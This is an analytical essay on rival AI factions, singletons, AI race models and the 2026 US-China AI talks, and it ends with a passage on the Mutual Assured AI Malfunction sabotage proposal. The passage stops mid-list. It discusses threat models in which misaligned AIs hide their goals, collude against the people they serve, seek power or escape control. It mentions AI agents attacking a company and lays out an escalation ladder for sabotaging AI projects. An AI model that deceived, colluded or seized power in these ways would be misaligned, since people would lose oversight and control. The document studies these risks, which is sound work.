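# A second powerful AI against the first: how a rival AI faction could block or delay a worldwide transition, and what it would mean for people

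## What a rival AI faction is and what it could block

A rival AI faction is a second powerful AI, or a group of AIs and the people, companies or states behind them, that opposes what a first AI is trying to do. Suppose one company's AI has become far better than any human expert at science, engineering and administration, and the company, backed by several governments, is about to let it reorganise medicine, industry and public services across the world. A second AI, almost as capable, runs in another country's data centres. Perhaps its owners oppose the plan, or perhaps they have lost control of it and it would use the factories for its own purposes. Either way, it can break into the first AI's computers, try to sway undecided governments, threaten a power grid or offer a deal.

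A transition here means a change that one AI or coalition would carry out for all of humanity. It might end most disease, or it might remove people from every decision that matters, so a rival that blocks it could harm people or protect them. Writers on the subject mostly have in mind a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Like present AIs, it would consist of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it would need compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run an AI. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model, so a thief can become a rival almost overnight. A faction would lose most of its power if it lost its data centres, however good its weights were.

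### Who opposes whom

In the most familiar case, two companies or two states each control an AI that does roughly what they ask, and they disagree about whose plan should prevail. Diplomacy can work here in principle, because the people in charge on both sides want things that other people understand. But both sides also have a reason to skimp on safety to avoid falling behind.

An aligned AI, which pursues what its developers or humanity intend, may instead face a misaligned AI that pursues other goals. A misaligned AI that is behind threatens a transition that people wanted, but if it is ahead, the aligned AI may be the only thing able to stop it. However, developers and humanity may intend different things. An AI that faithfully serves a would-be dictator, as its developers intended, counts as aligned under this definition, yet most of humanity might welcome a rival that opposed it.

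If both AIs are misaligned, people are bystanders. They may hope that the two will keep each other in check, but they also have to worry about collusion, in which AIs work together against the interests of the people they serve. Two AIs with otherwise different goals may both prefer a world in which nobody can switch them off, which gives them a reason to cooperate.

A misaligned AI that hides its goals can look obedient from the outside, so a government that thinks it is negotiating with another government's tool may be negotiating with an AI that neither government controls.

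### What opposition does to a transition

A rival can block a transition. In the example, it might destroy the data centres the plan depends on, or hold enough force in reserve that the company never dares to start. It can also delay the transition, through sabotage that takes a year to repair or a court case that lasts three years. It can force a compromise that changes the plan, so that the first AI runs its medical programme but gets no say over armies, or each AI gets its own part of the world. Or it can win and carry out its own transition instead.

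Compromise requires the most from the two sides. Each must be able to verify that the other is keeping the agreement, for example by inspecting its data centres. Compromise can also fail because of a commitment problem, in which both sides want the deal but one will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to.

Whether each of these effects is good or bad depends on what the transition would have brought and what happens instead. Blocking or delaying a transition that would have cured most cancers kills people, but the same sabotage would protect people from a transition that would have ended in the permanent loss of human control. Delay is the hardest of the four to judge, because even a good plan may benefit from a year in which people examine the AI that is supposed to carry it out. A compromise may give up part of a good future to avoid a war, and a compromise between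 two misaligned AIs may leave people out entirely. The value of replacement depends on how the rival's plan compares with the original and how much damage the struggle does. The people who have to choose a side may not know which sort of transition they are facing until it is over.

### Whether a leader would have a rival at all

All this assumes that a second AI exists and is strong enough to matter. There is a long-standing argument that it won't be. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world democracy, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that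 Earth-originating life will end up with one. One way this could happen is that an agency makes a breakthrough in AI and uses its decisive lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) develops the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals whether or not they resist. Much of its argument depends on how fast AI improves. Progress may accelerate once AIs do the research that improves AIs, a process known as an intelligence explosion. If going from human-level ability to superintelligence takes weeks, and the next project is months behind, the leader reaches superintelligence before the follower reaches human level. The outcome is unipolar, with one AI or coalition dominant. If the transition takes many years, several projects may go through it at the same time, and the outcome is more likely to be multipolar,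 with several holding comparable power.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this rough picture into a small model, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. The first AI to reach the necessary ability tries to disempower all others for good, and the second tries to put up a defence in time. Call the time needed to plan and execute an attack *A*, the time needed for a defence *D*, and the lag between the two AIs *L*. Both AIs first have to go through a takeoff of length *T*. The attack is ready at *T* + *A* and the defence at *L* + *T* + *D*, so the leader ends up alone if

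*A* < *L* + *D*.

The takeoff time *T* appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so on this account a fast takeoff does not by itself produce a single winner. This is surprising given Bostrom's work. Takeoff speed matters only indirectly, for instance if the leader emerges so advanced that its attack takes hours instead of months. The inequality also favours the leader, because the follower has to make up its lag before it can begin to defend itself.

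In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a lag of about 60 days, an attack time of about 6 days and a defence time of about 3 days make a single winner practically certain. With a lag of about 15 days and an attack time of about 30 days, the chance falls to roughly 0.3%. They also calculate that someone who is confident that the lag will last months and that attacks and defences will take days, and who assigns probabilities to the possible orderings accordingly, should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. These figures illustrate what follows from guesses, and the guesses about attack time have very little basis. The model also assumes that the leader knows it is first and wants to strike as soon as it can. That is a reasonable assumption about a ruthless AI, but a much weaker one about a company or a democratic government with an obedient AI and a lot to lose.

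### Whether people should want one

Bostrom thought a singleton could have real advantages, such as ending arms races and solving other global coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. His main worry was that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state ruins itself, other states may overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and the example of happier countries encourages reform. A bad singleton would face no such outside checks. A rival AI faction would be one of these checks, perhaps the last. But Bostrom also warned that creating a singleton by force against strong opponents could be damaging and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one could be too.

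Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor having several AIs rather than one. They suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned. If one AI dominates, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly master. If there are many, about a tenth will be advocates for people, and people may keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, much as small states do. They acknowledge that persistent war between the AIs could reverse this conclusion, because humanity might be a casualty of the fighting.

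The thought experiment has a gap that seems more serious than the authors' own caveat. The law of large numbers gives the predicted tenth only if the AIs turn out aligned or misaligned more or less independently of one another. Developers who use similar methods may well make the same mistake, in which case a hundred AIs would be no safer than one. A tenth of the AIs would also not necessarily hold a tenth of the power.

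Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a further reason not to assume that having many AIs would protect people. He sets out a six-step argument for existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, from AIs that plan, understand their situation and seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The fifth step is that some of this power-seeking will scale "in aggregate" until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. This could happen even if no single AI comes close to ruling the world, because many AIs, from different makers and with different aims, could each take a little control that people never get back. Carlsmith does not think the case for concern depends on a sudden, concentrated takeoff. He put the probability of the whole argument coming true by 2070 at about 5% when he published it, and raised it to above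 10% a year later.

A rival that holds back a dominant AI removes one way people could lose control but leaves others open, and whether it protects people depends on what it is trying to achieve.

### How close the rivals were in 2026

There are good records of how far apart the makers of present models are, though no company has published a measurement of two superintelligences. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks how long each model holds the top score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then led in turn up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks and a longest lead of 98 days.

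The seven-week figure makes the lead seem to change hands more often than it did, because companies often broke their own records. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the lead passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held it. After GPT-4, OpenAI led three times for roughly six to seven months each, while Google DeepMind led twice, for 16 and 23 days. Some of the margins were also tiny. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 by less than a point, well within the margin of error, and an earlier edition of the scores did not put it in the lead. The record has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point equals about four weeks of progress.

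Little had changed among the leaders by the end of November. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, first on its own index. But the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model led only at its most expensive setting, and that the leading models tied at 62 points one step down.

The distance to everyone else is larger. Anyone can download open-weight models, so a newcomer with enough chips could field an AI at least as capable as the best of them. Epoch AI found that these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in the years before. A stricter test put the 2026 lag at six months. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo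 177 days behind. The lag is longer for hacking skills, which would matter more in a conflict than writing skills. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In a contest between states, the gap that matters is between the United States and China. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14, and every record-setting model in that period was American. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the gap could widen to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting out chips and new defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In late November 2026 the best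 Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that counted against the Chinese models.

Judging by this record, a leader would have rivals, including very close ones among the American companies. But the public numbers probably make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have a strong reason to keep its best model private and use it to develop the next one. Its rivals might then learn how far behind they were too late to do anything about it.

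A few months may also matter far more at that point than they do now. At 14 points a year, a lag of 93 days comes to less than four points on Epoch's index. If AI-run research made progress ten times faster, the same lag would come to about 36 points, almost exactly the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The follower would face an opponent about two and a half years ahead of it at today's pace of progress, even if it went through the same explosion at the same speed three months later.

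The tenfold figure is an assumption, and even a large lead in ability doesn't guarantee victory. A follower that steals the leader's weights cuts its lag to almost nothing, and a state can prepare defences, or keep nuclear weapons, before it has its own superintelligence. Under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, a follower that is 93 days behind and needs three days to defend itself survives if the leader's attack takes more than 96 days. Copying malicious software onto a rival's servers could take far less time, while disarming a nuclear power might take much longer. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much a superintelligence would speed up disarmament.

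## The race between two AI projects: a model and the record of 2026

A rival can make a transition more dangerous without attacking anyone. If a company is a few months ahead and stops to test its AI properly, its rival may overtake it, so the company has a reason to test less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this worry into a short mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016, and researchers were still building on it in November 2026.

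### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could go without precautions. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so adding safety slows it by the same amount, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because the race is over once the first AI exists.

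The teams also care who wins. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 is just as happy for a rival to win, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out.

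The teams settle in a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. One team might reduce its precautions a little, the others might reduce theirs in response, and this could continue until no team would gain from cutting further.

### Two teams that know where they stand

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win. The follower then has a probability *s* of an outcome it values at 1 − *e*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − *D*, which is enough to overtake, and which is worth about *s* − *D*. Overtaking pays if

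*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to *D*/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. The leader always wins, and its safety is *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The follower gains nothing by overtaking, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it, and overtaking would mean cutting its own safety to 0.2, which is worth the same. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take complete precautions.

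The model expresses a lead as a fraction of the delay that full safety precautions would cause, so a leader with a lead of 0.3 could take 30% of full precautions and still be level with a follower that took none. If full precautions delayed a team by 310 days, a lead of 93 days, which was Raschka's estimate for the best open-weight model, would come to 0.3. If they took three years, the same lead would come to about 0.08, and at an enmity of 0.6 the chance of disaster would be about 86%. Nobody knows how long it would take to make a superintelligence safe, so a three-month lead could be comfortable or almost worthless.

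### More rivals and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ describes a technology in which skill matters much more than recklessness. When μ is close to zero, any team can win by cutting corners, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

They then compare three situations. In the first, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team may know its budget, for example, but not how hard the problem is. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each such gain is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* with *n* teams. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(*en*). In the second situation each team knows only its own capability,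 and in the third every team knows everything.

With an enmity of 1 and μ set at 2, the formulas give two teams no risk of disaster if neither knows any team's capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both know both. With five teams, the risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. In this example, adding teams raises the risk in all three situations, and it is lowest when teams don't know any capabilities.

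In the model, information about a rival can, surprisingly, make a team less safe. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Without any information, a team can't react to a close race, so it chooses one level of safety for the average case.

There are exceptions. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than to know only their own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know each other's capability and 78% if they don't. Adding teams can also reduce risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

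Armstrong and colleagues conclude from this that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, which would reduce either the number of competitors or the enmity between them. They are more cautious about secrecy, because teams that hide their progress find it harder to build the trust they may need to reach an agreement.

### What the model leaves out

The model is simple enough to solve because it leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, all teams have the same enmity toward each other, and the team with the highest score always wins. The follower can't sabotage the leader or offer it a deal, and no government can order either to stop.

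The assumption of certain victory probably makes the race look safer than it would be. In the worked example, the follower's threat to cut its safety to 0.2 keeps the leader's safety at 0.5, but the follower never wins, so its recklessness does no direct harm. If luck played some part in the race, the follower would occasionally win, and its AI would then have an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

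Several later models replace the single choice with a series of choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams must complete a number of development rounds and can act safely or unsafely in each. Safe teams pay a cost, while unsafe teams move faster but run a personal risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market's profits during the race in proportion to their speed, and the chance of disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped precautions. This seems closer to the actual AI industry, where companies earn money from each AI model along the way. The repeated rounds also let a team change course after seeing what its rival does.

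*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause, a promise to share extremely large profits from AI, to the original race model. If the losers also receive something, a rival's victory should hurt them less, which would have much the same effect as lower enmity.

The newest models deal more directly with speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts and estimates the size of each: discounting of the future, a disaster risk that falls partly on others, and the contest for the prize. It also applies its model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. According to the paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that splitting an industry into more companies shifts its resources towards speed. This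 agrees with Armstrong and colleagues on the number of teams, though for a different reason.

In Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

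This appears to contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. The findings probably differ because the teams can do different things with what they know. In a race with a single choice, knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, a firm can also use what it knows to check that its rival is still holding back, and speed up if it isn't. A continuing race fits the proposals of 2026 better, because any agreement to slow down would need some way for each side to see what the other is doing.

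There is also some weak experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to make more unsafe choices, and it also links unsafe choices to the opponent's behaviour and to momentum from the first round. However, the races were short and artificial, and the main findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers hadn't registered in advance. A player's unsafe choices also endangered only that player, whereas much of the worry about AI is that a disaster would hit everyone.

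In a related study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played the same sort of game and differed in how they responded to risk, to opponents and to being ahead or behind. But a model that could recite the rules did not always keep track of the state of the race, and describing the same game in a different but equivalent way could change how it played. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how an AI would advise a company in a real race.

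### Companies that asked for a slower race

On 28 July 2026, in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signers. The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which they say the world currently "lacks" (Fortune, 2026).

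The signers asked for less than many headlines suggested. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They reasoned that no company or country can slow things down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, written when the letter had 1,224 signers, thezvi likewise reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination. He endorsed it and would have gone somewhat further.

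Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the day after the letter appeared that he had discussed the "need" to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among the people building AI that progress may soon have to slow, and a belief that no single lab can risk slowing first. This closely resembles the situation in the model. A company can sincerely prefer a race in which everyone is careful and still cut its own precautions in the actual race.

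In a letter published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Doing so would test whether the companies can coordinate without waiting for a treaty between the United States and China.

The companies also had less freedom to race than the model assumes. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. American officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. A government can evidently slow companies on its own territory, but it has no such power over a rival state, and the American government's main argument against slowing down concerns China.

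### Would a careful leader lose?

In September President Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that others wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead of China by at least a year and perhaps a year and a half. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

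The worked example helps test this argument. The lead is again 0.3 and the enmity 0.6. In the middle row below, the leader takes full precautions alone and the follower does what is best for itself.

| | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | Value to leader | Value to follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.5 | 0.2 | Leader | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Only the leader holds back | 1 | just under 0.7 | Follower | about 30% | 0.28 | 0.7 |
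| Both take full precautions | 1 | 1 | Leader | 0% | 1 | 0.4 |

Trump's fear has a basis here, because a leader that slows down alone loses the race. But the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 30%, so a person in a third country who didn't mind which side won would want the leader to slow down even if the follower refused.

This result depends on the follower noticing that the leader has held back. The follower can then raise its safety from 0.2 to nearly 0.7 and still win. If it doesn't believe that the leader has slowed down and stays at 0.2, it wins with an 80% chance of disaster, so secret restraint would be worse than open racing.

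Trump's figures also weaken his conclusion. If full precautions take a year and the United States is a year ahead, the lead is 1 and an American project can be completely careful at any enmity the model allows. With Epoch AI's average gap of seven months and the maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is about 42%. But these results treat the United States as one team, and American companies also race each other. If full precautions take a year, a company seven weeks ahead of the next American company has a lead of only 0.13, so most of the pressure to cut corners may come from inside the country. The American government could slow its companies together and still keep much of the country's lead over China.

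According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American controls whatever happened in the talks. The model supports the suspicion that a slowdown would protect the American lead, because if both sides take full precautions, whichever was more capable at the start is certain to win.

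The follower is still better off with the agreement (0.4) than without it (0.2). But its gain shrinks as enmity rises and disappears at an enmity of 1, where a safe American victory is as bad for China as a catastrophe. Only the follower is tempted to cheat. If the leader holds back, the follower can get 0.7 by overtaking, whereas the leader wins anyway and gains nothing by cheating. This differs from a standard prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses, in which both sides are tempted. Real companies and governments may all feel tempted because they don't know who is ahead.

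Attempts to increase the lead have mixed effects for the same reason. On 16 November the American Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from such rentals by the end of 2027, according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times. A larger American lead leaves more room for safety if nothing else changes. But if the rules raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and resentment raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

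*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more broadly against racing. A race takes time and resources away from alignment research. It also makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and it encourages secrecy, which hampers public debate. Officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a more than ten percent risk of losing control of AI. A country with high enmity behaves this way in the model.

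### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments had very little to build on, as their last official talks on AI had taken place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

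*US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the first talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI were due in mid-September. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during consultations on trade.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 24 September the two leaders agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue got its name because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on the agreements, under which the next exchange was due by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans in its own statement.

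Such a channel could matter in an emergency. If an AI escapes from a Chinese company and begins to attack American computers, officials in Beijing could tell Washington what happened before officials there conclude that China has attacked. But a telephone line doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and in September the two governments still had to work out how it would operate.

The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Hours earlier, Trump told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He added that AI had some bad elements and that people had to be careful with them. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk".

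Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, saying the technology "may be too super". This was a change of tone from a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. However, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The agreement has no known terms yet for slowing AI development, or even for testing AI before release.

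Bessent said on the same day that the two leaders had agreed on something more specific, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This was one leader's proposal, and it didn't mention the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

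Even a firm version of the rule would barely change the race between AI projects, because it would restrict what armies do with AI but let companies keep building it as fast as before. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a plan to draw up an "action plan" for a stable relationship. Within days, China's Commerce Ministry complained that the new American chip rules violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on restricting exports of some minerals used in chips, so the broader trade truce held.

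On 1 December the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby said the United States was seeking "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes growing contact between the two countries' armed forces, including a two-day meeting on crisis communications in early November. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days. These contacts could lower enmity a little, which is valuable in the model even without an agreement on AI. But they don't let either government verify how carefully the other's companies work.

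### Is the race partly a story?

People in this debate often talk about a race, but they can exaggerate how close it is, and some benefit from doing so. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carries dangers separate from those of an actual race. ÓhÉigeartaigh knew the formal argument well, since Armstrong and colleagues thank him in their report.

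The critics' first objection is that the companies benefit from saying China is about to win, because it gives them an argument against regulation and for faster approval of their data centres. The claim is also hard to check, because companies keep their best models private and governments keep their intelligence about each other secret.

People should be more suspicious because of how American officials use the race. Trump says the United States is so far ahead that it shouldn't share anything, and also that it can't risk slowing down. Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips and had ordered few of the advanced American ones it was still allowed to buy. These claims could all be true, since a country can be behind in chips and close in models. But officials contradict themselves if they call the same lead large when they discuss sharing technology and tiny when they discuss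 safety.

If the critics are right, the exaggeration itself could cause a disaster. Suppose the real lead is 0.6 and the enmity is 0.6, so the leader can take complete precautions. If the leader wrongly believes that its lead is only 0.3, it will choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster will rise from zero to 50%. Exaggerating enmity is even easier than understating the lead, because enmity depends on what people think a rival would do if it won.

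There is good evidence that the race is more than a public relations exercise. The lead among American companies has changed hands repeatedly since 2023, which is hard to explain if the race is only a sales pitch. Amodei and other senior people also signed a letter asking for the means to slow their own industry down. The letter is weaker evidence, because the signers asked governments to do the work and gave up very little themselves.

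When both sides believe they are in a race, that belief can also create one. American officials restrict chip exports because they think China is trying to catch up, and Chinese companies build their own chips partly because they expect more restrictions. The companies may have overstated the race when it suited them, but each of these decisions gives the other country more reason to believe in the race.

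## Sabotage of a rival's AI project: the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction proposal

A country that is losing an AI race can attack the leader's project, an option the race model leaves out. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that powerful states would sabotage a rival's AI rather than let it dominate them, and they proposed using this threat to deter any state from seeking dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would attack if attacking meant its own destruction.

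Researchers at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) soon published critiques. Hendrycks and Khoja answered them that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

### Why a state would attack first

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, it may be able to develop weapons faster than China can respond, and perhaps disable China's nuclear forces. If it loses control, a misaligned AI threatens China as much as it threatens America. The Chinese government therefore has a reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects. The American government would have the same reason if China were ahead.

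The argument therefore holds even if the AI is perfectly obedient. China would have grounds to sabotage an American AI that its owners meant to use to cure diseases for everyone, because American leaders could later change their minds. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS essay, that promises would do little to help, because nobody could make the United States keep them once it was dominant. The United States could write into its AI's rules that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor without this safeguard, but Delaney thinks American leaders may be reluctant to restrict themselves that much.

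The threat is this severe only if the leader gets far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a small lead could grow quickly through fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion".

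Nuclear weapons are a more serious problem for the argument. Delaney points out that a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even a very good attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If the Chinese government is confident that its weapons would survive, an American superintelligence is less of a threat to it, and it has less reason to risk a war by attacking first.

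### From espionage to open attack

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder of possible responses. A state starts with espionage to find out how far the other project has got. It can then sabotage the project covertly, for instance by degrading a training run, and after that launch open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres come next, followed by broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's own list of possible Chinese actions goes as far as nuclear strikes, though he thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

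Starting low gives the target a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether a limited attack is enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that current AI projects are easy to attack. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of this, but only with time and money it would rather spend on getting ahead.

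To keep the standoff stable, the proposal calls on governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and to keep discussing their red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. It also calls for inspections of data centres and for governments to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to rush to superintelligence. Delaney adds that, for people who favour this approach, companies could build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

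The advice about security is awkward because Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. If foreign agents can get into a data centre to disrupt a training run, they may also be able to copy the model's weights, which could create a new rival.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to racing, but warns that good security may make AI projects very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. A missile strike would then be the only remaining threat, so a government that discovered a dangerous project would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing another country.

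### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. They also recommend making the standoff more stable and relying on it while AI develops. People often treat these as one claim, but someone could accept the prediction and still think that governments should try to escape the situation.

Delaney breaks the forecast into three steps and guesses how likely each is, with the United States in the lead:

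- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
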